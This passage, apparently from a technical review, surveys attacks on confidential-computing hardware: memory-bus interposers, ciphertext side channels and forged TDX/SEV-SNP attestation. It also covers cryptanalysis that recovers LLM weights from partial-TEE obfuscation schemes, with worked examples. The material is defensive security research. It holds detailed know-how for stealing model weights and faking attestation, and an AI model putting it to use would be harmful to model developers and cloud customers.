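An attacker may be able to learn from encrypted memory without decrypting it, because the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone with an interposer can exploit this. On SEV-SNP the hypervisor can do so in software, since by default it can read the encrypted bytes of a protected page.

A neural network gives such an observer plenty to look at. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero after each layer, so that a layer computes

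y = max(0, Wx).

A 16-byte block of y that is all zeros has the same ciphertext each time the network writes it to the same address. The host learns which parts of the layer were inactive by watching which ciphertext blocks repeat over many requests. Which parts are inactive depends on the weights W as well as the prompt.

HyperTheft, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2024, used ciphertext side channels to steal model weights. The attacker records the ciphertexts that a protected neural network produces as it runs, and a second network, trained in advance, turns the record into a set of weights. These weights are meant to behave like the victim's model, but they are not an exact copy. HyperTheft targeted conventional neural networks much smaller than today's large language models, so it is not evidence that anyone can recover a trillion weights this way.

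The attack is also less of a threat when a confidential GPU runs the model, because the host cannot read the GPU's memory and the encryption of data sent to the GPU gives identical tensors different ciphertexts. It is more relevant to models that run on the CPU and to the parts of a GPU service that still run there.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows how an attacker who controls the hypervisor can learn more from ciphertexts. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor move a guest's encrypted pages in memory, and the hardware deterministically re-encrypts each page for its new address. If two pages moved in turn to the same address produce the same ciphertext, they contain the same data. An attacker who can place a guess about an unknown value in the guest's memory, for instance by sending the guest a message, might test the guess by comparing ciphertexts in this way.

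AMD's newer processors have an optional defence, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted bytes. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a reply to a research paper of that name, treats such side channels as out of scope for SEV-SNP but lists ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 as a countermeasure. TDX blocks these reads without a special option. Ciphertext hiding does not help against attacks on the Reverse Map Table, and Mior's debugging and attestation tests both worked with it switched on.

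Neither AMD nor Intel hides which memory addresses a program uses. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises a tool that observes the memory access patterns of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. A language model's tokenizer splits a prompt into word fragments and looks them up in a table, so its memory accesses could reveal words from the prompt unless its developers guarded against this.

### Earlier attacks and their fixes

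The history of TEEs is largely one of researchers finding holes and manufacturers closing them, sometimes with a new product. In 2018, Foreshadow used transient execution to attack SGX's attestation keys, and Intel responded with microcode updates. The first version of AMD's SEV left a virtual machine's registers unencrypted, so AMD added register encryption in SEV-ES. CacheWarp, published in 2023 and the forerunner of StackWarp, let a host take control of programs inside SEV-SNP machines. *WeSee* (2024) sent false interrupts to SEV-SNP guests to trick them into leaking encryption keys and running the attacker's code. Linux developers hardened the guest's handling of these interrupts. In 2025, Google researchers reported a flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode onto AMD processors. According to MiTAC Computing, a server maker, AMD fixed it with new microcode and, on some machines,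 an SEV firmware update. Wilke's doctoral thesis (2025) examined SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP to assess how far the current generation delivers the security it promises. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel's November 2026 disclosures included critical vulnerabilities in TDX software.

### The thin record on confidential GPUs

Researchers have published little on software attacks against Nvidia's confidential GPUs, including in 2025 and 2026. The most relevant finding comes from the IBM and Ohio State researchers, who observed a leak of bookkeeping data on the H100. The leak does not expose prompts or weights.

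The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the GPUs are secure, because Nvidia keeps most of the components closed. Researchers have examined AMD's PSP firmware much more closely, partly because AMD has published source code for it.

An attacker may not need to break the GPU, because the confidential virtual machine on the CPU handles the prompts in plaintext and holds the session keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU. A host that used Mior to read this machine's memory could take those keys and decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. It could also pair a genuine GPU with a malicious virtual machine with a forged measurement. The GPU's attestation report would be valid, and a key service that checked the reports from both would not detect the forgery.

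### From the test bench to a patched cloud server

A successful laboratory attack shows that a guarantee failed on a certain processor with certain firmware, not that the attack would work on a server with the fix installed. Mior's 1,000 successes show that the attack is very reliable on the machine the team used, but they don't measure how many cloud servers are vulnerable.

A fix protects customers only if their software rejects older firmware, since an operator can leave a server unpatched on purpose. A server may also receive the fixes for Mior and Skyfall well after AMD has finished them, because AMD tells customers to get those BIOS updates from their server maker.

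None of the start-up attacks shows that an ordinary cloud customer could attack other customers. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde tested Fabricked on their own motherboard instead of a rented cloud machine, because providers restrict customers' changes to the firmware and a mistake could have left the machine unable to start. A provider can change the firmware on its own servers, so the laboratory set-up is fairly realistic for an attack by the provider.

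Outsiders sometimes gain substantial access to a host. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reports that researchers used a bug in Linux's virtualisation software to read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a rented virtual machine. This bug alone would not have been enough for Mior, because reading a host's memory does not give an attacker control of its hypervisor or BIOS. SEV-SNP would have helped here, because the intruder would have found other customers' protected memory encrypted.

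The number of separate flaws is more worrying than any single one. RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all became public within about 14 months. They have different causes, but all undermine the PSP's control over the data that SEV-SNP relies on. A customer who requires the latest firmware is protected from the attacks AMD has fixed, but more will probably be found.

Switching to Intel avoids these particular flaws. Schlüter and Shinde note that Staleus does not apply to TDX, which does not rely on a separate security processor the way SEV-SNP does. But it is hard to say whether TDX is safer overall. The Fabricked researchers also wanted to examine how Intel checks the routing inside its chips, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. TDX may therefore have fewer known start-up attacks partly because it is difficult for outsiders to look for them.

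## Laboratory attacks that need physical access

The attacks in the previous section needed only control of the host's software. Other attacks also need someone to open the server and fit an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Manufacturers can often fix a software flaw with new firmware, but these attacks exploit how the processor's circuitry encrypts memory. Intel has told researchers that a microcode update cannot change this encryption in existing chips.

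### Sixteen values, sixteen ciphertexts

A processor encrypts data only as it leaves for the memory modules. AMD puts the encryption engines in the memory controllers and leaves cached data unencrypted, because encrypting on every cache access would be too slow. An interposer therefore captures only ciphertext. But on current AMD and Intel server chips the encryption is deterministic, so the same key, address and data always give the same ciphertext.

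Suppose the clinic's program stores an urgency score from 0 to 15 at one fixed address, padded with zeros to fill a 16-byte block. Such a block has 2¹²⁸ possible ciphertexts, but only 16 of them can appear at this address while the key stays the same. An attacker submits one case for each score and records the ciphertext it produces. After these 16 cases, the attacker can read every later patient's score without the key. An attacker who can't choose the cases, but learns their scores some other way, needs about 54 cases on average to see all 16 ciphertexts if all scores are equally common. Even an attacker who knows no scores can guess that the most frequent ciphertext stands for the most common score.

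This doesn't work directly on a random 128-bit number, because the dictionary would need 2¹²⁸ entries. But programs often process long secret numbers in small pieces. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation used in digital signatures. The program fills a table with 2ʷ precomputed results, then works through a secret number k in pieces of w bits, copying the matching table entry into a working variable for each piece. If w is 4, the table has 16 entries. An observer who can recognise the encrypted entries learns four bits of k from each copy, and all of a 256-bit k from 64 copies.

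In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the program picks a new k for every signature. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n.

Here h is a hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

An attacker can therefore recover the private key by watching a single signing operation. This works even against "constant-time" code, whose speed and memory addresses don't depend on the secret, because the leak comes from repeated ciphertexts.

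In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker snooping on the memory bus could learn about an enclave from the addresses it accesses, which travel unencrypted. It also noted that data crosses the bus only when the processor can't find it in its caches, an obstacle that later attackers had to overcome. Chuang and colleagues, whose own equipment cost less than $1,000, cite a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment used in the 2020 attack.

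### Four interposers in twelve months

A passive interposer only records traffic, while an active one changes it. Researchers disclosed two of each between September 2025 and September 2026.

| Attack | Type and reported cost | Products affected | What the attacker got | Other control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Active, $50 | Server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to SGX enclave memory, SGX's provisioning key, false SEV-SNP attestation | Host's privileged software |
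| WireTap, September 2025 | Passive, under $1,000 | Server SGX with DDR4 | SGX attestation key | Host's operating system |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Passive, under $1,000 | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel's provisioning key, signing keys inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine | Host's operating system |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Active, $159 | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | A TDX victim's memory, a forged TDX measurement | Hypervisor, operating system and BIOS |

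DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The costs exclude the researchers' time and skill. For example, DDRop's $159 is the cost of parts per device when building ten, and doesn't include development or assembly.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM grew out of an earlier attack, BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment to break AMD's protections, according to SecurityWeek. BadRAM relied on aliasing, so Intel and AMD added firmware that looks for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

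Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that start-up check and redirects addresses only afterwards, so the check finds no alias. The researchers write on their website that this takes "just a flip of a switch" and lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

The damage was greater on server SGX because all its enclaves share one encryption key. Ciphertext saved from one enclave decrypts correctly in another enclave that later uses the same address. According to an abstract of the researchers' conference talk, reposted by cysecstream (2026), they could read and write any enclave's data in plaintext. They also extracted the provisioning key that SGX's attestation depends on. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, but the researchers still bypassed attestation completely on AMD systems with current firmware.

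WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used the dictionary method to extract an SGX attestation key. The researchers said this "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (The Hacker News, 2025). According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took less than 45 minutes, and the team tried it on four blockchain networks. They joined the test version of Secret Network with a forged report and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. Researchers had already obtained this network's master key in 2022 by exploiting unpatched processors, but patching does not stop WireTap.

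### TEE.fail and Intel's provisioning key

TEE.fail extended the dictionary attack to DDR5, and therefore to TDX. Chuang and colleagues built the interposer with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

The interposer was useful only to an attacker who also controlled the host's operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, but the equipment could monitor only one channel of one module, so the researchers changed the kernel to place the data they wanted there. They also had to force the data out of the caches and control the victim's execution precisely enough to know what they were recording.

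The target was a small Intel enclave that holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Both SGX and TDX attestation depend on this enclave. In simplified form, the chain of signatures is

Intel → PCK → attestation key → report.

With a stolen provisioning certification key (PCK), the researchers could certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any report. The PCK came from a machine that Intel's verification system rated "UpToDate", its highest status. In one test, a forged report with nonsensical measurements still received that status. Rejecting old firmware does not prevent this attack, because the machine's firmware was current.

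Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives a time of about fifteen. The figures may cover different steps, but either is short enough for a technician to do the work during ordinary maintenance.

The result on AMD was more limited. Chuang and colleagues report extracting signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on SEV-SNP. Ciphertext hiding was available on that processor, but it only keeps the encrypted bytes from the hypervisor, and they remain visible on the memory bus. Unmitigated Risk, in its timeline, instead credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from SEV-SNP as well as TDX.

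*TEE Anchor* explains that SGX and TDX hold attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them in use. AMD's root secret stays in the chip, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting it from EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors with software alone. The researchers first ran their own code on AMD's security processor and then exploited weak access controls around the fuses that store the secret. As explained earlier, updating the firmware does not restore trust in a chip whose secret has been extracted.

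An attacker may not need an attestation key. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key from the Secret Network program running in an enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. A loader that receives model weights also uses a private key, to recover k, the key that decrypts the weights. If the loader's code processes that private key in small pieces, an interposer could expose the private key in the same way.

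### Passing Nvidia's check without a TEE

With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could also pass off unprotected GPU work as confidential. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, the software whose key service appeared earlier. One hosted notebooks for running code, and the other was a front end for a language model. The deception works like this:

1. The attacker runs the application on a machine with no TEE protection.
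2. The attacker uses the stolen key to forge a TDX report with the measurement the user expects.
3. The attacker obtains a genuine report from a confidential Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presents it with the forged one.
4. The user's software finds both signatures valid and sends its data, which the attacker can read in ordinary memory.

The GPU's report is accurate, but it describes a GPU that isn't doing the work. Normally, the program inside the confidential virtual machine on the CPU would connect to the GPU, check it and confirm the pairing. Here, no such virtual machine exists, and the attacker's software falsely confirms the pairing instead. The same attack could also work against a key service that requires both reports before releasing model weights.

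This means that a confidential GPU can offer no stronger assurance than the CPU attestation that accompanies it, at least until the GPU's report is tied to the CPU in a way that a stolen CPU key can't forge. It isn't evidence that anyone has broken Nvidia's chip.

### DDRop and the write that never arrives

DDR5 changed how the processor sends addresses to memory, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that they could drop writes instead. Their interposer makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and blocks the warning to the processor. The old value stays in memory and decrypts correctly.

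In the earlier consent example, DDRop would discard the 0 that records a patient's withdrawal, and the program would keep reading the old 1, which is a failure of freshness. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the attacker never has to read or forge anything.

The researchers used this to attack TDX's page tables, which map a virtual machine's pages to locations in physical memory. Only the TDX module, Intel's trusted software, is supposed to be able to change these tables. When the module creates a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the memory still holds data that the attacker prepared in advance, and the processor treats that data as a valid page table. The attacker's own trust domain can then access any physical address on the machine. According to the researchers, this step works every time.

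They used that access in two ways. In one, they targeted the debug bit, a setting that determines whether the host may inspect a victim's memory. The attacker's domain can overwrite the block containing this bit, but it encrypts with its own key. The processor decrypts the block with the victim's key and gets random-looking noise, so the bit has a 50% chance of becoming 1. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success after j attempts is

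1 − (1/2)ʲ,

or 99.9% after ten. Once the bit is set, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext and puts the original block back. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

In the other, they forged the measurement of a trust domain they launched themselves. The record holding the measurement uses that domain's own key, so this time the attacker can write exactly the intended value. The TDX module then produces a valid report that identifies a malicious virtual machine as a trusted one. As with Mior, the attacker doesn't need to steal an attestation key because the machine itself certifies the false measurement.

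DDRop also affects SEV-SNP, where it can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data, but the debug and measurement demonstrations were on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system; earlier attacks had only read data.

### Which integrity mode stops which attack

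TDX runs in logical integrity mode by default. This mode's ownership mark does not detect the debug attack, because the write to the victim's memory comes from protected code, although in the wrong trust domain. In cryptographic integrity mode, the write fails the check because the tag depends on the domain's key.

| Attack | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading repeated ciphertexts, as in TEE.fail | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
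| Redirecting addresses, as in Battering RAM | Does not stop it | Gives additional protection |
| DDRop, setting a victim's debug bit | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| DDRop, forging the attacker's own measurement | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

Neither mode prevents the dictionary attack, because a tag that detects changes doesn't vary the ciphertext. The Battering RAM entry follows Intel, which recommends cryptographic mode against aliasing but doesn't claim that it blocks every such attack. An attacker can still forge their own measurement, because the targeted record uses the same key as the attacker.

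Cryptographic mode is therefore the better choice for a cloud customer worried about snooping by other parties. It is much less useful to a model owner, because an attacker can still present a malicious virtual machine as the approved loader and ask for the weights.

### Who counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD treat attacks with physical interposers as out of scope for their products. Intel adds that customers "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting." But confidential computing is usually sold as a way to avoid having to trust the cloud provider, and the provider has physical access to the servers.

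De Meulemeester and colleagues make this objection, arguing that the technology is supposed to protect data even from the provider. Chuang and colleagues see a gap between design and use. Manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. How much this gap matters depends on who has physical control of the machine.

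The manufacturers' position is strongest in a guarded data centre. Google's sites have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so a stranger isn't going to walk in and fit an interposer, but an employee or contractor might. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. KU Leuven (2025) warns that an attack can leave no trace, whereas *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers interposers a "loud" method because several people would probably have to know. Both could be true, since colleagues may notice someone opening a server even if software records nothing.

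The same post describes secret legal demands as more likely, and cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023. That figure is weak support, because such letters can demand only certain records, such as subscriber details, and not the contents of a server's memory, though other legal powers reach further. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, calling the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary "a bad one". Glaze thinks the technology's purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive. Physical attacks don't refute that more modest aim, though many customers think they are buying more.

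Guards at one data centre also can't protect customers from a key stolen somewhere else. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and forge a report for a machine that supposedly runs in the cloud. The clinic may therefore be talking to an unguarded machine even if every machine its provider owns is secure. According to the post, anyone can run Google's published virtual machine firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looks like one from Google's data centre. When the post was written, Google did not sign anything in the report to show that the machine was its own, though work on this was reportedly under way. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestation did include such a signature.

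An AI developer that installs its model at a hospital must protect its weights from the hospital itself. The hospital has no reason to attack its own servers for patient records it already has, but it may have reason to attack them for the weights. It controls the room that holds them, and an interposer costs very little next to a valuable model. Manufacturers exclude this attacker from their threat models, although it is the one the developer worries about most. DDRop's forged measurement suits such an attacker particularly well, since it needs only the attacker's own machine and virtual machine. The developer therefore needs locked racks, seals, inspections or a contract it can enforce. RAND also calls for physical protection of valuable weights.

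**A hostile hardware owner.** Some blockchain projects let anyone contribute a server that produces a valid attestation report. Here the exclusion removes nearly all of the protection, because the owner can spend weeks with the machine and has no guards to get past. Adding more operators makes it worse if each one holds the same secret. If each of N operators has an independent chance q of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

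1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

At q = 1% and N = 100, this comes to about 63%. Adding operators can still help with integrity, because an honest operator can spot a wrong result. After the 2025 attacks, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

The researchers' criticism is decisive when the machine's owner is hostile, and strong when the machine is on customer premises. It is much weaker when the machine is in a well-run data centre, provided the customer can verify that it is there.

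### Repairing the hardware

Stopping the dictionary attack requires encryption that changes on every write. The original SGX did this with a counter:

c = E(K, a, v, p),

where v increases each time the program writes to address a. The same data then gives a different ciphertext, and if v is protected from rewinding, the processor can also detect old data. This one change addresses both TEE.fail and DDRop, but the processor has to keep track of v for every part of memory.

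According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. In a simple design with an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line, a server with 1 terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes for the counters alone, plus space for the tree described earlier that protects them. More compact designs are possible, but Chuang and colleagues consider encryption that is both secure and scalable a problem for further research.

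Cryptographic integrity mode is already available on some Intel processors, but it leaves two of the four problems in the table above unsolved.

Another approach puts security hardware in the memory module, so that the processor and the memory can authenticate the traffic between them. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes this for small devices that compute inside memory. It treats the memory bus as untrusted and keeps shared cryptographic state at both ends. Because commands arrive in order, such a link could detect a missing write with a single counter at each end, as the encrypted connection to a GPU does. But it would need new processors and memory modules, and the customer would also have to trust the memory maker. *YAVIN* is also a research design for devices much smaller than a terabyte-scale AI server.

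### Proving who has the machine

Since new hardware will take years, several projects try to prove that a machine belongs to an organisation with good physical security. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer's software checks that the certificate matches the identifier in the attestation report. A report forged with a key stolen from a server in someone's basement would carry that server's identifier and fail the check. In tests, the check added about 5 milliseconds.

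| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only, and intended for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation the customer trusts | Prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for each of the chip's reports, and the chip may have its own flaws |
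| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses from several organisations | In-person checks are hard to scale |

The comparison comes mostly from *TEE Anchor*, whose developers have an interest in the result. Their 5-millisecond figure also excludes the greater work of running a secure certificate system and tracking every server. For example, an organisation that sells a machine has to revoke the machine's certificate, or the new owner can present it as still being in the old data centre. On Intel's platforms, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates old ownership endorsements, which helps if someone may have stolen its keys.

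None of these schemes stops an attacker who works for the organisation that signed the certificate. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes that case. One reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether the advice amounted to "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS", the three largest clouds, and for physical security it does. The TEE can still keep out an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, but the clinic has to trust the people who can open the server.

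## Cryptanalysis of schemes that keep only part of a model inside the TEE

The attacks in the last two sections broke the hardware's protections. Some systems can leak a model's weights even when the TEE works perfectly, because they do most of the computation on an ordinary GPU outside it. They disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU, so an attacker only has to undo the disguise to steal them.

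### Why designers split a model

Most of these systems are for developers who install a model on a customer's hardware, such as a phone, a car or a hospital's server. The likely thief is then the device's owner, who can read everything in the GPU's memory.

A phone's TEE is too small for a language model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that Arm's TrustZone typically offers 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory. One weight matrix from one layer of LLaMA-3 8B takes up 224 megabytes in the number format the paper uses. Servers with TDX or SEV-SNP have enough memory, but their processors multiply matrices far more slowly than a GPU. *LoRO* (2025), which proposes a splitting scheme, reports that running everything in the TEE made responses 112 times slower, compared with 1.49 times for its own split.

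Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation, while steps such as rescaling the numbers between layers take little. Designers therefore run the multiplications on the GPU and keep the lighter steps in the TEE.

Early designs kept a few sensitive layers inside the TEE and left the rest readable. *No Privacy Left Outside*, by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, showed that a thief could use a public model to help infer the hidden parts. Some newer systems still shield only selected parts. For example, *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the most sensitive parts of a LLaMA-2 model in an SGX enclave and runs up to 4.7 times faster than a version entirely inside the TEE. Most recent designs disguise the weights they send outside the TEE.

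### Disguising a two-by-two matrix

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and its input is x = (5, 6). The correct answer is

Wx = (2·5 + 1·6, 3·5 + 4·6) = (16, 39).

The developer wants the GPU to do this multiplication without learning W.

1. Before installing the model, the developer swaps the columns of W. The result, W′, has rows (1, 2) and (4, 3). The GPU gets W′, and only the TEE knows about the swap.
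2. The TEE has to swap the numbers in x to match. But the owner already knows x, because the GPU produced it in the previous step, and could spot the swap by comparing x with what the TEE sends back. The TEE therefore adds a random noise vector first, say m = (7, 2). This gives (12, 8), which it sends in swapped order as (8, 12).
3. The GPU computes W′ × (8, 12) = (1·8 + 2·12, 4·8 + 3·12) = (32, 68).
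4. The TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, Wm = (16, 29), and gets (16, 39), the correct answer.

TransLinkGuard, published in 2024, protects language models with secret permutations and noise in this way. A real matrix has thousands of columns, so the thief cannot try every column order. Because the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, fresh random noise hides the order completely.

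Other schemes use scaling. Soter (2022) multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number, and the TEE divides the GPU's result by the same number. If the secret number is 3 and the GPU returns (48, 117), the TEE recovers (16, 39).

In step 4 of the noise method, computing Wm takes as much work as computing Wx, the multiplication that the method was meant to keep out of the TEE. When Saini and colleagues tried it on an SGX server with LLaMA-3 8B, the first token took 187 seconds for a 128-token prompt.

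### What goes wrong when the noise is reused

A designer can avoid this cost by preparing a few noise vectors n₁ to n_K in advance, along with their effects Wn₁ to Wn_K. For each request, the TEE mixes them with new random coefficients:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

Wm = α₁(Wn₁) + … + α_K(Wn_K)

With K = 10, the delay before the first token falls to 3.61 seconds. But the noise is always a mixture of the same ten vectors, so it is much less random than it looks.

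The weakness is easiest to see in the two-by-two example with a single noise vector, n = (7, 2). The owner controls everything outside the TEE and can give the TEE any input.

1. The owner enters (0, 0) several times. The TEE returns only swapped noise, such as (2, 7), (4, 14) or (10, 35). All these points lie on one line.
2. The owner finds a formula that gives zero everywhere on that line. For a point (a, b), it is 7a − 2b.
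3. The owner enters (1, 0). Without a swap, the TEE would return (1, 0) plus noise, and the formula would give 7. With a swap, it returns (0, 1) plus noise, and the formula gives −2, whatever the noise was.

The owner gets −2 and knows that the TEE swaps the columns. Fresh noise would scatter the points over the whole plane, and no such formula would exist.

Saini and colleagues do the same in thousands of dimensions. They enter zeros slightly more than K times to learn the space that contains the noise, and build a matrix that cancels everything in it. They then enter a 1 in each position in turn to see where the permutation sends it. The permutation for the first layer comes from the scrambled word vectors at the model's input, and each layer they solve lets them attack the next.

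| Model | Queries for one layer | Minutes for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At these rates, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the 405B model about nine days. The attack program used only one processor thread, so an attacker could go faster. The stolen 8B model is an exact copy, with the same score on a mathematics test. It runs at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needs the TEE.

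The attack assumes a flawless TEE and an attacker who knows the design but not its secrets. It also assumes the TEE will answer thousands of strange requests. A TEE could limit or refuse them. Saini and colleagues did not test this defence, but they point out that it would leave the underlying flaw in place.

Their claim of a total break needs qualification. They measured the speed of the protection on real SGX hardware but ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols. They also assumed that TransLinkGuard (TLG) would have to reuse noise for large models, so they broke a "TLG-like" system. The 405B result is the time taken to recover one layer's secrets, not a complete model. The algebra is still convincing, and an attacker could probably recover the weights from any system that reuses noise like this and accepts chosen inputs.

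Two simple countermeasures failed to stop the attack. If the TEE mixes a random subset of the stored vectors each time, the attacker needs more samples but still always succeeds. Increasing K lengthens the attack only proportionally, and in a TEE with 128 megabytes, K cannot exceed about 56 for LLaMA-3 8B.

A trusted server could instead send noise vectors and their effects to the device, each for a single use. The device would then depend on a network connection, which removes much of the reason to run the model locally. A simple version of this design would also need to send more than 2 megabytes per token for LLaMA-3 8B, based on the sizes Saini and colleagues give.

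### The integrity checks in Soter and TSQP

An attacker who controls the GPU can also make it return wrong results, for example to degrade the service or get past a safety filter. Soter and TSQP (a 2025 scheme for models with compressed weights) try to detect this by hiding test inputs among the real ones. The TEE already holds the correct outputs for the tests, and it treats the session as untrusted if the GPU gets one wrong.

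Soter has to create the tests with little computation, so it makes each one by combining ten stored vectors for which it computed the outputs in advance. This causes the same weakness as before, except that the attacker now has to separate the tests from genuine data.

Saini and colleagues collect two batches of everything the TEE sends to the GPU. Each batch contains enough tests to span the ten-dimensional space they come from. The genuine inputs differ between the batches, so the spans of the two batches overlap only in the test space. From then on, the attacker returns correct results for vectors in that space and tampers with the results for all others. Finding this space only requires observing what the TEE sends, so blocking unusual requests would not help.

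In simulations, the attack worked every time once the attacker had enough samples. However, the simulations drew the genuine inputs from a normal distribution. Real inputs have more structure, which might make the shared space harder to isolate. Saini and colleagues describe the attack for Soter and say it also applies to TSQP because TSQP uses the same mechanism.

### Matching disguised weights to a public model

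Other attacks work because many private models are fine-tuned from public ones. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker can tell from the public model roughly what the private weights were before they were disguised.

Suppose the secret W from the example, with columns (2, 3) and (1, 4), came from a public matrix with columns (2, 3.1) and (1.1, 4). The developer multiplies W's columns by 2 and 3 and swaps them, so the GPU holds (3, 12) and (4, 6). Scaling a column doesn't change the ratio of its second number to its first. That ratio is 4 for (3, 12), which is close to the ratio of about 3.6 for (1.1, 4) and far from the 1.55 for (2, 3.1). The thief can therefore match the columns to the public ones and undo the swap.

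In August 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues used this idea in *Game of Arrows* to break five schemes, recovering the private weights with over 98% accuracy. They also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column so the directions no longer match. They argued that undoing this was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is very difficult.

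The repair lasted a year, until Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that its security argument was backwards. A security proof must show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten their scheme to look like the hard problem, which doesn't rule out easier attacks.

An easier attack was possible because every column contains some multiple of the same secret vector, whose direction stands out when the thief analyses all the columns together. Liu and colleagues estimate the direction, remove it and match the columns as before. In six tests, they recovered at least 99.92% of the matches without querying the protected model. The full attack on BERT-base, a small language model, took under 12 seconds.

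Adding more secret vectors does help. With 512 of them, the stolen BERT model agreed with the original on only 48% of answers, about what random guessing would achieve when labelling film reviews as positive or negative. But removing a disguise made from 512 vectors takes the TEE about as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications itself, so there is no longer any reason to use the disguise.

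Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that this problem is general. They write the weight disguises of seven published schemes, including Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, LoRO and ArrowCloak, as special cases of one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L)DP

P reorders the columns of W, and D scales them. S changes a few entries, and L adds mixtures of a few secret vectors. The TEE can undo each of these with little computation only because each leaves most of W's structure intact.

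The Collapse attack produced copies with an average accuracy of about 90% against each of the five schemes tested and against the full formula. A thief with the undisguised weights would get 91%, and one with only the public model and the same small set of training examples would get 63%. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, so this work provides less evidence about large models than Saini's paper does. Collapse also needs a public base model, whereas Saini's attack works even on a model trained from scratch.

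Changing the disguise regularly can make the weights easier to recover, because each change of keys gives an attacker another, differently disguised copy of the same weights. Collapse compares at least four such copies. Saini's advice never to reuse a secret is consistent with this, because it refers to fresh noise at full strength, not to a series of weak disguises.

### Repaired schemes

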